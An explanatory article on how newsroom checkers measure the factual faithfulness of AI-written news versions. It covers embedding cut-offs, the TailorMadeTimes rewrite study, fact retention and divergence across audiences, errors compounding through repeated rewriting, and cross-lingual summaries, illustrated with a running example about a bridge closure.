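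Hobbs and Hinson (2026) present *GauntletScore*, a system from their company Genstrata that combines two decision models with a general language model. The system splits a claim into parts, asks the models a closed question about each part and stores every answer. It starts from even odds that the claim holds, and each answer can shift the odds only by a limited amount. A contradiction counts only when two models agree on it. The system matched the best single checker, scoring about 80% on a scale where guessing gives 50%.

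The two-model rule suits an office where false alarms wear people out, which is the reason Hobbs and Hinson give for it, but it lets through more errors than their strictest model would alone. For some facts, a newspaper might want an editor to check whenever any one model flags a problem. If one of three models flags the reopening date of a bridge, an editor can check it in half a minute.

### Why "six weeks" passes for "six months"

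The cheapest family of checkers compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers or more that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness for two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the lists' magnitudes. Two identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts usually score much lower. A checker that uses this score pairs each fact in one text with the most similar fact in the other and accepts the pair if the similarity reaches a cut-off.

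"The bridge stays closed for six weeks" is false when the source says six months, but it shares six of its seven words with the source sentence. "You won't be able to drive across until November" is a fair rendering of the six months and shares none. Similarity scores tend to favour the false sentence because they depend on wording and topic at least as much as on meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this pattern in a set of instructions and altered copies. Reversed instructions shared an average of 72% of their vocabulary with the original, while faithful rewrites shared 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the rewrite did.

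Frias also audited a working system that used a similarity cut-off of 0.60 to decide whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same. The system caught none of 56 changes in meaning. All of them scored above 0.83, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" (0.96). Changed quantities and units were among the errors that similarity scores ranked worst, along with "must" weakened to "should". The collections were small and one person labelled them, but the gap between 0.60 and 0.83 is wide.

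Embedding models are particularly weak with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% or 5%. On average, the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is harder than noticing that two figures differ, because it requires a sense of which number is larger, but the result suggests that embeddings hold little usable information about numbers.

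The scores of right and wrong texts overlap, so raising the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested what language models know about researchers. Answers that showed real knowledge had an average similarity of 0.88 to the reference biography, while wrong answers, many of them fluent but made up, averaged 0.80. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) argues that the overlap grows as models improve, because older models' errors went off topic and newer models' errors sound right.

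The families also differ in how well their scores match human judgments. Song and colleagues compared them on 2,246 news summaries that human readers had marked for factual errors. The correlation with the human scores was 0.83 for the method of Laban and colleagues, 0.74 and 0.84 for two question-and-answer methods, and 0.83 and 0.84 for two judge-model methods. Correlations for methods based on shared words or similarity ranged from 0.01 to 0.72. The summaries came from older systems, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than those of current models.

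### Numbers, names and dates

The other checkers are weakest on figures, so it makes sense to compare figures separately, with a program that doesn't interpret the text. The program converts every number in the version to a standard form and looks for it in the source. The Marfield report contains 4 May, 7.5 tonnes, a fifth, six months, two of eight and £2.4 million. The Spanish version contains 4 May, 7.5 tonnes, £2.4 million and six weeks, which is not in the report.

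This works only if the program keeps each number with its unit. A program that compared only the figures would find a six in both texts and miss the error. The standard form also has to treat "a fifth", "20%" and "£200 in every £1,000" as equal, or the program will wrongly flag the rewording that a plain-English version needs. Names are simpler, because the program only has to flag any person, place or organisation that the source does not mention.

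A match shows that a figure occurs in the source, but not that the version uses it correctly. "Shops will lose £2.4 million" would pass because £2.4 million appears in the source as the cost of the repairs. The program also can't detect a missing "may". So it can only supplement a claim-by-claim check, which is how Hobbs and Hinson use theirs. Their number rule and one other special rule together decided 189 of 29,320 claims.

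### Setting the cut-off

Entailment models, decision models and embeddings all return a number, so developers have to choose a cut-off above which a claim counts as supported. Usually, people first label a few hundred pairs of statements as "same fact" or "different fact". The checker then scores the pairs, a program tries every possible cut-off, and the developers keep the one whose results best match the labels.

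"Best" has several definitions. Let *a* be the number of same-fact pairs that the checker accepts, *b* the different-fact pairs that it wrongly accepts, *c* the same-fact pairs that it misses and *d* the different-fact pairs that it rightly rejects. Two common measures are

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (a / (a + c) + d / (d + b))

Suppose that editors in Marfield label ten pairs, six of them the same fact and four different, and try two cut-offs.

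| Cut-off | Same-fact pairs accepted | Different-fact pairs accepted | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The lower cut-off has the better F1, even though it lets three of the four errors through, because the F1 formula leaves out *d*. The higher cut-off has the better balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the safer measure for checking news, where a wrong match can send somebody to a closed bridge.

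The human labels contain a cut-off too. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) had people rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted 3 and above as faithful. Any checker tuned to those labels will therefore learn to accept middling answers.

A cut-off chosen on one set of texts may not suit others. Frias tried to repair the similarity check by accounting for overlap in wording. He fixed its settings on one set of texts and tested it on two others, where its balanced accuracy was 0.75 on one and 0.53, close to guessing, on the other. Even for a single embedding model, the best cut-off differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with much shared wording and pairs with little. A version in simple English and a version with a political slant will share different amounts of wording with their source, so each kind needs its own labelled pairs, and the final test should use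 stories not used for tuning.

### The TailorMadeTimes check

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, combined several of these methods and ran them on 59,092 article versions. The team's news app, TailorMadeTimes, offered Associated Press (AP) stories in up to eight versions. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, both current models at the time, to write them. "Regular" was a summary of about 300 words, and the other seven were rewrites of Regular: Conservative, Liberal, Entertaining, Less Complex, More Positive, More Negative and Facts Only.

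Readers noticed how the rewrites differed from Regular. In a separate survey, 1,169 people compared pairs of articles without being told which was which. About 80% correctly picked the more entertaining, positive, negative or simple article, and about 70% correctly picked the political and Facts Only ones. Guessing would give 50%. So the high scores for factual agreement can't be explained by rewrites that barely changed anything.

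The factual check had five steps:

1. GPT-4.1 nano extracted the facts from each version, sentence by sentence.
2. GPT-4.1 sorted them into core facts, enough for a faithful account in one or two sentences, and supplementary facts.
3. An embedding model paired each core fact with the most similar fact in the other text, and a similarity of at least 0.66 counted as a match. The team chose 0.66 because it gave the best F1 on 400 pairs labelled by hand.
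4. GPT-5 took each core fact without a match, read the whole of the other text and decided whether the fact was there after all.
5. A separate comparison covered dates, statistics and percentages.

In the results, "kept" is the share of Regular's core facts that appear in the rewrite, and "supported" is the share of the rewrite's core facts that appear in Regular.

| Rewrite | Kept: embeddings | Kept: after GPT-5 | Supported: embeddings | Supported: after GPT-5 | Numbers kept | Numbers supported |
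|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 88.4% | 96.8% | 87.5% | 95.9% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Liberal | 90.0% | 98.0% | 87.7% | 95.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Entertaining | 72.0% | 97.5% | 73.5% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| Less Complex | 76.7% | 98.2% | 78.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| More Negative | 83.5% | 96.2% | 79.9% | 91.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| More Positive | 82.3% | 91.3% | 83.2% | 95.3% | 97.7% | 100% |
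| Facts Only | 86.4% | 96.2% | 87.4% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| All | 82.4% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 96.3% | 98.9% | 99.7% |

On embeddings alone, the Entertaining and Less Complex versions look like the worst rewrites because they change the most words, but after GPT-5's second check they are among the best. For example, in one pair that the embeddings missed, the Regular version gave harm to "home-state industries, jobs, and programs" as the reason for Republican pushback, while the Less Complex version had lawmakers worried about industries in their states. The similarity was only 0.59, but the rest of the Less Complex article contained the details missing from that sentence.

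More Positive and More Negative changed the news most. More Positive lost 8.7% of Regular's core facts, more than twice the share lost by any other rewrite. In More Negative, 8.2% of the core facts had no support in Regular, and the next highest figure was 4.7%. A model can make a story more cheerful by dropping bad news, or grimmer by adding some. In one story's Regular headline, Republican lawmakers "Push Back" on parts of a government reform, while the More Positive headline began "Republicans Collaborate". The app refused to make stories about death or terror more positive, so these losses came from stories it had accepted as suitable.

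The overall figures of 96.5% and 96.3% probably overstate the rewrites' accuracy, for three reasons. First, the check compared them with Regular, not with the AP story. If the shopkeepers' version of the Marfield report were the "Regular" one, a simplified rewrite could keep every fact in it, score 100% and still not mention the ambulances. If Regular kept, say, 90% of the important facts in the AP story, a rewrite that kept 96.5% of those would have about 87% of the AP story's important facts. Trained assistants did compare rewrites with the AP originals during the study, but Chopra and colleagues describe this as a safeguard and give no error rate for it.

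That first step would still need measuring with newer models. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public ranking from October 2026 in which the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% when summarising documents. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

The re-examination by GPT-5 has a more basic flaw. It covered only the facts without a match, so it could add matches but not remove any. It turned four out of five misses into matches. Every pair that scored above 0.66 remained a match, even if a number, a "may" or a "not" had changed. If one in twenty of the embedding matches were false, the share of core facts kept would fall from 96.5% to about 92%. The number check covers part of this gap, but Chopra and colleagues describe it as a comparison of numerical values, and it's unclear whether it would catch a change from months to weeks.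 Sending GPT-5 a random sample of the accepted pairs as well would have given an estimate of how many were wrong.

Finally, the scores counted only core facts. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4.1 labelled 5 of Regular's 22 facts as core. The other 17, labelled supplementary, included the legal challenges to the reform and the critics' argument that it exceeded the president's powers. A rewrite could have dropped both without lowering its score. An invented background detail would not have lowered the "supported" score either, unless GPT-4.1 had classed it as core. That score is therefore narrower than faithfulness, which covers every claim in a version.

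### What readers chose

Chopra and colleagues then gave the app to 3,478 people in the United States and recorded what they read. For ten days, participants earned a dollar for each day they read at least three articles, whichever version they used. Some could switch between versions. One group's options included the political rewrites, and another's included Facts Only instead.

People offered the political options spent 37% of their reading time in Regular, the default, 17% in Liberal, 14% in Entertaining, 12% in Less Complex, 10% in More Positive, 8% in Conservative and 2% in More Negative. Democrats spent 24% of their time in Liberal, and Republicans spent 25% of theirs in Conservative. When Facts Only was offered, people spent 46% of their time in it and 18% in Regular.

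Weighting each rewrite's losses by its share of reading time in the group with political options gives an average loss of about 2% of Regular's core facts. More Positive accounts for roughly two-fifths of that loss, though it gets only a tenth of the reading time. More Negative adds very little when people can choose their version. But in a control group, where each person received one fixed, unlabeled version, those given More Negative kept reading about as much as the others after the payments stopped.

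Facts Only is popular, but its instructions tell the model to remove subjective assessments, and news contains many assessments that readers need. In the Marfield report, the engineers' warning (E2) and the traders' estimate (E3) are both judgements. A model following the instructions could remove them and leave the bridge's closure unexplained. Facts Only kept 96.2% of Regular's core facts, about the average, but it might do worse on a test restricted to attributed judgements.

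Being able to choose a version raised people's satisfaction with their news by 0.19 standard deviations when the options included Facts Only, and by 0.09 when they included the political rewrites. On a 15-question quiz about stories from the app, the control group got about 8 right, and the groups with a choice did not do measurably better or worse. Because the control group also read AI-written versions, the quiz can't show whether people would have learned more from the AP originals.

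## Comparing the versions with one another

Readers also compare versions and will notice if theirs disagree. A short argument shows that most comparisons between pairs of versions are unnecessary for finding contradictions, but it doesn't help with omissions.

### Why checking against the source goes a long way

If the source is consistent, there is a possible situation in which all its claims are true. If the source also entails every claim in versions A and B, then all of those claims are true in that situation too, so the two versions do not contradict each other. The same reasoning covers any number of versions.

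An editor with *n* versions can therefore make *n* checks against the source instead of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons between versions. For eight versions, that means 8 checks instead of 28 comparisons. Checking against the source also catches errors that all the versions share. If all eight wrongly gave the closure as "six weeks", none of the 28 comparisons would reveal the error.

When two versions contradict each other, at least one of them contains an unsupported claim, so only the unsupported claims need comparing. The three Marfield versions make fifteen claims, and the source supports all but two, "the bridge is unsafe" and "six weeks". Comparing each of these with the other two versions takes four comparisons. "Six weeks" contradicts the "six months" in both other versions. "The bridge is unsafe" contradicts neither the other versions nor the source.

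Editors need to compare added details across versions even when those details are consistent with the source. Suppose the Marfield report gives no location for the temporary crossing, and a model puts it upstream of the bridge in one version and downstream in another. The two versions contradict each other, although neither contradicts the report. An editor who removes every unsupported claim has no additions left to compare.

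### Where the argument breaks down

The argument assumes true entailment, which automatic checkers only estimate. Yu and colleagues used an entailment model to decide which facts a version kept. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model agreed with people on 88.3% of 103 judgments. Most of the disagreements were over facts that people found in the text and the model missed, so the researchers lowered the cut-off to 0.4, which raised agreement to 91.3% but still left nine disagreements. The lower cut-off is reasonable for measuring retention, but with it the model can accept a fact that it rates as more likely unsupported than supported.

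Two claims can each be close enough to the source to pass a check against it and still conflict with each other. For example, the Marfield bridge should reopen in early November, and a lenient checker might accept both "shut until the autumn" and "shut until the winter". Two neighbours who read different versions would then disagree about when they could drive across.

Ambiguity in the source causes a similar problem. The traders say that the closure "could cost shops a fifth of their takings", which might mean the shops on Mill Road or all the shops in Marfield. If one version mentions "Mill Road shops" and another "the town's shops", a judge model could accept both by reading the source differently each time, although the source strictly entails neither. The reporter probably knows which shops the traders meant, and the editors can add this to the list of essential facts before a model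 writes anything.

The source may also contradict itself. If the headline gives 4 May and the last paragraph 5 May, a checker that looks for the best-matching source sentence will pass a version with either date. Checking the source against itself once would catch the contradiction.

A source that quotes people who disagree is still consistent. Suppose the Marfield report also quoted a haulier who insists that the bridge is safe for heavy lorries. The engineers can have given their warning and the haulier can have rejected it, so versions that keep both attributions cannot conflict. But if one version drops "engineers say" and another drops "the haulier says", one reader is told that the bridge may not be safe for heavy lorries, and another that it is. A careful judge model would reject the haulier's claim as a plain statement, but a lenient one would accept it because the source quotes a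 nearly identical sentence.

It helps to record how each version treats a disputed claim. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) records separately whether an article contains the claim in full, endorses it, or rejects it. An article that reports both accounts and leaves the matter open can contain the claim without endorsing or rejecting it. With such a record, an editor could see that one version treats the haulier's view as an open question and another treats it as a mistake.

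### Divergence

None of this detects omissions. A version can leave out any amount of the source and still follow from it without contradicting any other faithful version. Checks of factual accuracy miss omissions too, including those done by a media professional who told Yu and colleagues about making "ten short versions" from one master article.

To calculate divergence, let KA be the set of essential facts that version A keeps and KB the set that version B keeps. Then

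D(A, B) = 1 − |KA ∩ KB| / |KA ∪ KB|

One way to compare two versions is to divide the number of facts that both keep by the number that at least one keeps. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the Jaccard distance.

| Marfield versions | Both keep | At least one keeps | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-English and Spanish | E1, E4 | E1, E2, E4 | 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 |
| Spanish and shopkeepers' | E1, E2 | E1, E2, E3, E4 | 1 − 2/4 = 1/2 |
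| Plain-English and shopkeepers' | E1 | E1, E2, E3, E4 | 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 |

The Spanish and shopkeepers' versions both have a retention of 0.75, but their divergence is 1/2, the highest possible for two versions that each keep three of four facts. The plain-English and shopkeepers' versions share only the closing date.

Once a checker has established which facts each of eight versions keeps, calculating the divergence between all 28 pairs is simple arithmetic. If every version keeps every essential fact, every divergence is zero, so a publisher that requires full retention doesn't need the formula.

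A divergence of zero can also mean that every version leaves out the same facts. If all three Marfield versions dropped the traders and the ambulances, they would agree perfectly. Under the convention Yu and colleagues use, even two versions that keep no essential facts have a divergence of zero. Divergence is therefore meaningful only alongside retention.

Average divergence also gives every fact the same weight and doesn't identify which one is missing. A simple tally of how many versions keep each fact shows which ones were dropped. In Marfield, all three versions keep the closing date, two keep the engineers' warning, two keep the ambulances and one keeps the traders' estimate. An editor can act on that more easily than on the average divergence of 0.53.

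### A newsroom test with five audiences

In November 2026, Yu and colleagues published a test that measured retention and divergence in AI-written versions of real news. They chose twelve articles, four each from Germany, Australia and China, half of them national and half local. Four models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3-32B) adapted each article in its original language for five audiences:

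- people aged 16 to 24 who get their news mainly from social media
- radio listeners aged 65 and over
- readers with an intermediate level (B1) in the language
- people in a small town in a named region
- specialists in the subject

Each model received two prompts. The basic prompt asked only for an adaptation of 120 to 180 words in English or German, or 250 to 350 characters in Chinese. The other added that the model should change only the form and preserve the facts, who said what, how certain each statement was and the balance between positions. Twelve articles, five audiences, four models and two prompts make 480 versions. The five versions of an article produced by the same model with the same prompt form ten pairs, for 960 pairs in total.

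A judge model first rated whether omissions had changed the story's main idea. It found no such case in the 480 versions, and human checks of 40 versions agreed every time. An editor skimming these versions would probably have been satisfied.

The essential facts fared worse. A researcher and a journalist had chosen between two and four of them per article.

| Model | Retention, basic prompt | Retention, prompt to preserve meaning | Gain in points | Overall retention | Mean divergence |
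|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.2% | 82.1% | 8.9 | 77.6% | 0.240 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 77.8% | 82.8% | 5.0 | 80.3% | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.6% | 79.9% | 6.3 | 76.7% | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 2.8 | 70.8% | 0.292 |

The rewrites omitted roughly a quarter of the essential facts, although two to four facts should fit comfortably into 120 words. The prompt to preserve meaning helped every model, but only modestly, perhaps because it told models not to change the facts without specifying which ones to keep. An obvious next step would be to list the essential facts in the prompt, which the test did not do.

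DeepSeek rewrote a German article about converting vacant buildings into affordable housing. Its version for young readers explained the policy's aims but left out that safety requirements would stay in force. Its version for B1 readers included that detail. Both versions could pass a check against the source, but a young reader might still conclude that the government was relaxing the safety rules to get the homes built.

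The test can't establish whether the description of the reader caused such differences, because each model wrote only one version for each combination of article, audience and prompt. A second attempt for young readers might have included the safety requirements.

A rough calculation shows how much divergence chance could produce. Suppose the described reader made no difference, and every version kept each essential fact with the same probability *p*, independently of the other versions. Both versions in a pair would keep a given fact with probability *p*², and at least one would keep it with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The expected divergence would then be about

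1 − *p* / (2 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.76, roughly the average retention in the test, this comes to 0.39, which is higher than the mean for any of the four models. The measured values are probably lower because models tend to keep the same prominent facts each time. So the divergence in the table could have arisen even if the audience had no effect. To detect an effect, a newsroom would need a matched-pair audit with several versions per audience, which would show whether versions for different audiences diverge more than versions for the same audience.

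The results by audience do not show a consistent effect either. The two versions that differed most were those for young people and small-town readers with Qwen (0.410), older listeners and B1 readers with GPT-6 Luna (0.326), and B1 readers and specialists with Gemini (0.323).

The short lists also make the scores coarse. If an article has only two essential facts and one version drops one of them, the divergence between that version and a complete one jumps from 0 to 0.5. The entailment model's mistakes have the same effect, because a fact it fails to detect in one version counts as a difference between the two.

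### Versions of versions

All the Marfield versions come directly from the source, but a publisher may make versions from other versions, as the TailorMadeTimes app did with its summaries of AP stories. If each step keeps a share *r* of the essential facts in its input, *k* steps keep *r*ᵏ of the source's essential facts. Three steps that each keep 90% leave 73% (0.9³), while three versions made separately from the source would each keep 90%.

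Errors also pass from one version to the next. A flawless Polish translation of the plain-English version would still contain the false claim that the bridge is unsafe, so every check should use the original source, whatever text the model worked from.

The formula assumes that each step loses the same share, but losses were less regular in experiments on repeated rewriting. For *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate BBC articles into another language and back up to a hundred times. In one article, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing £50,000 car. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000. After a hundred, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation. Chains through French lost much less, and stricter prompts and less random word choice also reduced the damage.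 The models had seven to nine billion parameters and are now well behind the leading ones, so the size of these errors is a poor guide to current systems.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and an invented 195-word story about a city renovating its libraries. Each copy of the model received a text and passed the important parts on to the next copy, for a hundred steps. On average, 8.8 of the story's 26 facts (34%) survived. Nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 steps, by which point the text had shrunk to about 50 words. After that, the number of surviving facts stayed at about nine.

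Some kinds of fact disappeared more often than others. The name of the city survived in every run, dates in about a third, and percentages and quotations in fewer than a quarter. A single step removed half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase". In the Marfield story, a version like that would still mention the bridge but drop the "may". A text on data privacy that set out three points of view kept, on average, fewer than one of them. The instruction to share "the important parts" encourages shortening, so a chain of full-length adaptations would probably lose less. Still, the order in which facts disappeared suggests which kinds to check first.

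Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader restored almost none of what had been lost. People who read the final texts found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts, so reader complaints are unlikely to reveal the loss.

Repeated rewriting also changes how certain a text sounds. Belem and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of sentences from radiology reports more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, almost all the change came in the first rewrite. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, along a chain of rewrites. After a hundred steps, all ten were near the middle of the scale, so the emphatic texts became milder and the tentative ones firmer. The two studies differ on what happens to confident claims, but both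 suggest that a cautious claim, like the engineers' warning, tends to become more certain as it is rewritten.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and subtitles. They asked for an edit and then its reverse, such as splitting a ledger by category and then merging it again, so a perfect model would restore the original. After ten of these round trips, the three best models had lost about 25% of the content on average, though average losses can hide a few very bad cases.

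GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. If it had kept losing the same proportion each time, it would have ended at 56%. In many rounds the document came back almost intact, but in a few its score fell by 10 to 30 points or more, and these large failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. An editor who samples a few chains could easily see only good ones.

The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but got it wrong. In news, better models would then make fewer omissions but more contradictions. The tasks were harder than adapting a news story, because many required reorganising a whole document. Newer models probably do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models on this test rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

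### When the source is corrected

Suppose that on 1 May the council postpones the Marfield closure from 4 May to 11 May. The editors update the report and make a new Spanish version, but forget to update the plain-English one. Each version is faithful to the report as it stood when the model wrote that version, but the Spanish one gives 11 May and the plain-English one gives 4 May. The argument that reduced the comparisons from 28 to 8 relied on all the versions having the same source, and they now come from two different versions of the report.

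News agencies had this problem long before AI. Subscribers copy agency stories into their own systems, so a later correction does not update the copies (Poynter, 2018). Embedding the story, as sites embed a video, would let one change reach every copy, but subscribers could no longer adapt the text. Embedding therefore cannot solve the problem for AI-written versions, which are meant to be adapted.

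Corrections are also slow to reach copies that nobody is responsible for. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examined 845 problematic citations of retracted papers. Wikipedia's editors had removed 55% of the citations and added a retraction note to 12%, but 33% remained uncorrected.

Checking a version against the source can leave an error in place when the source itself is wrong. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes how official texts, including EU laws, stay online with their original mistakes while the corrections appear in separate notices. A checker that has only the original text will approve a version that repeats the mistake. The paper proposes adding a field to each document's record that links to its correction. Larger models chose the corrected version when the prompt included such a label.

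Correcting one version may not be enough if a model also reads the others. In Liu's experiment, AI writers produced articles over five rounds from accounts of the same event, with inaccurate accounts outnumbering accurate ones by three to one. Some writers also received the previous round's articles, while others received more outside accounts instead. In the final round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles by writers who had read earlier articles, compared with 85 of 96 by the others. However, fewer of the writers who had read earlier articles endorsed the claim (14 compared with 22). They were repeating it as something that others had said. The increase in articles containing the claim was small, and one of the four models, Kimi K2.6, accounted for six of the seven extra articles.

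Liu then replaced the false detail in some of the earlier articles with a vague phrase. Across the twelve claims in the main test, the writers repeated the errors about as often as before. In one case, the edit replaced "Houston" with "one location" in a statement about where most posts placed a NASA briefing. The next writer put Houston back because the outside accounts still included it. Similarly, a chatbot that reads the corrected Marfield report alongside two old versions might write that accounts differ on the date.

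Publishers have the most control over the versions they keep themselves. If they record which revision of the source each version came from, they can find every outdated version as soon as the source changes. They then need to check only the corrected fact in each one and replace the versions that have it wrong. They can't recall an alert that readers have already seen or a text that a chatbot wrote for one person. For those readers, the new version should state that the bridge closes on 11 May and that the earlier date of 4 May is wrong. If it gave only the new date, people or models that see both dates would have to guess which is current.

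## Versions in other languages

An editor who reads no Spanish could approve the Spanish version of the Marfield report without noticing that it has "seis semanas" (six weeks) instead of "seis meses" (six months). A model that writes for Spanish readers must both adapt and translate the story, and it can make mistakes in either task. The checker then has to compare texts in two languages.

### Three routes

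A system can turn an English article into a short Spanish version in three ways.

| Route | Text produced on the way | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise, then translate | A short English summary | A fact lost from the summary is missing in every language, and each translation can add its own mistakes |
| Translate, then summarise | The whole article in Spanish | A mistranslation anywhere in the article can reach the summary |
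| Do both at once (the direct route) | None | Errors of selection and translation arrive together, so nobody can tell which job went wrong |

The same routes exist for other adaptations, such as a shopkeepers' version in Spanish.

Summarising first helps to keep the versions consistent. If 24 translations come from one English summary, they all start with the same facts, and any differences between them come only from translation. On the other two routes, the model chooses the facts again for each language. The drawback of summarising first is that anything the summary leaves out is also missing from all 24 translations.

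### What translation can do to a fact

Figures are written differently in different languages and countries. "7.5 tonnes" becomes "7,5 toneladas" in Spain, and a program that doesn't recognise decimal commas will report an error in a correct version. An English billion is a thousand million, while a Spanish "billón" is a million million. A date written as 4/5 means 4 May to a British reader and 5 April to an American.

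Names are also hard to translate and check. "Calle del Molino" is a fair translation of "Mill Road", but a driver won't find it on any sign. In Arabic or Korean, the model has to spell "Marfield" by sound, and a program that flags unfamiliar names may flag every spelling. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that when models failed to match a name across languages, their answers to factual questions in those languages rarely agreed. The experiments tested factual recall, but a model that confuses two names could also confuse them in a translation.

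Negation and caution often depend on word order. In Spanish, "puede no ser seguro" means "may not be safe", but "no puede ser seguro" means "cannot be safe". Swapping the first two words turns the engineers' warning (E2) into a certainty.

Some languages can also attribute a statement through the verb form. In a German newspaper, "die Brücke sei nicht sicher" means that somebody else says the bridge is unsafe, while "die Brücke ist nicht sicher" is the paper's own statement. English has no everyday verb form that does this, so a translator has to add a phrase such as "engineers say" or lose the attribution.

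Some words have no exact equivalent. "Manslaughter" in English law covers both some deliberate killings and some negligent ones, which Spanish law classifies separately. A translator who picks "asesinato" accuses the defendant of murder. Explaining the English term would be more accurate, but the explanation would count as an addition.

### A test in 24 languages

In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the three routes on 200 English news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Four open models summarised each article in 24 languages: Qwen3.5 in two sizes (2 and 9 billion parameters), Tiny Aya Global (3.35 billion, built for many languages) and gpt-oss (20 billion).

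A judge model marked the summaries on a five-point scale for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The table gives the average marks for consistency, the criterion closest to faithfulness, grouped by how much text and software exist for each language. The well-resourced group has 15 languages, including Spanish, Korean and Turkish. The middle group has six (Hindi, Greek, Thai, Hungarian, Persian and Bengali), and the least-resourced group has three (Burmese, Khmer and Georgian).

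| Model and its mark in English | Route | Well-resourced | Middle | Least-resourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B (4.42) | Summarise, then translate | 3.71 | 3.28 | 1.55 |
| | Translate, then summarise | 3.79 | 3.29 | 1.67 |
| | Direct | 3.65 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Tiny Aya 3.35B (4.46) | Summarise, then translate | 4.09 | 3.95 | 3.20 |
| | Translate, then summarise | 4.14 | 4.03 | 2.02 |
| | Direct | 4.25 | 4.12 | 3.25 |
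| Qwen3.5 9B (4.80) | Summarise, then translate | 4.50 | 4.23 | 4.02 |
| | Translate, then summarise | 4.51 | 4.23 | 4.01 |
| | Direct | 4.57 | 4.32 | 4.08 |
| gpt-oss 20B (4.61) | Summarise, then translate | 4.32 | 4.06 | 3.50 |
| | Translate, then summarise | 3.89 | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| | Direct | 4.33 | 4.06 | 3.28 |

Every model did best when it summarised in English. On the direct route, the smaller Qwen model scored 2.39 points lower in the least-resourced languages than in the well-resourced ones, while the larger Qwen model scored 0.49 points lower. Size doesn't explain everything, because gpt-oss has more than twice as many parameters as the larger Qwen model, but its gap was 1.05 points. Tiny Aya, with a sixth of gpt-oss's parameters, scored nearly as high as gpt-oss in the least-resourced languages.

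Group averages can hide large differences between languages. Tiny Aya's average of 3.25 on the direct route includes 4.43 for Khmer and 1.50 for Georgian, so a publisher would need the figure for each language it plans to use.

Translating the whole article before summarizing it was the riskiest method. It cut Tiny Aya's score in Khmer from 4.43 to 2.01 and lowered gpt-oss's scores in all three groups. Ryu and colleagues attribute such losses to translation errors that carry over into the summary. Only the smallest model did better with two steps than with one in every group.

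For the other three models, summarising first and then translating never scored more than 0.17 points below the direct route. That small difference is worth accepting because an editor can correct the English summary before anyone translates it.

All these scores depend on how well the judge model reads Burmese or Khmer. Scores near the top of the scale may also hide differences, as they did in the ServiceNow team's tests.

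One weakness of the reference summaries is that experts wrote them in English and Google Translate produced the versions in the 24 languages. GPT-4o-mini then checked the translations for problems, and those it flagged were redone. It flagged 16 of 200 in Georgian and none in Thai, and in every language it rated fewer than 2.5% as seriously wrong.

Ryu and colleagues used these references for secondary scores that count shared words or compare embeddings. Such scores may favour text that resembles machine translation. In Spanish, for example, Tiny Aya's two-step summaries shared more words with the references than its direct ones (0.38 and 0.41 against 0.34), although the judge model rated the direct ones more consistent with the article.

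### A semi-final and an allegation

One article in the test said that Hibs (the Edinburgh club Hibernian) would play Falkirk in the semi-finals of the Scottish Cup. The same model's German summary kept the semi-final, its Hungarian summary changed it to the final, and its Turkish summary moved it to a "Champions Cup". Turkish is in the well-resourced group, so a publisher can't assume that such errors happen only in smaller languages.

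The German summary also has an error. In the article, another team hopes to go four points clear in second place, but in the German summary it hopes to extend its lead over second place, which would mean it is top of the table. The Turkish summary got this part right. Readers of the two summaries would therefore be wrong about different things, and checking only the semi-final would have missed the German error.

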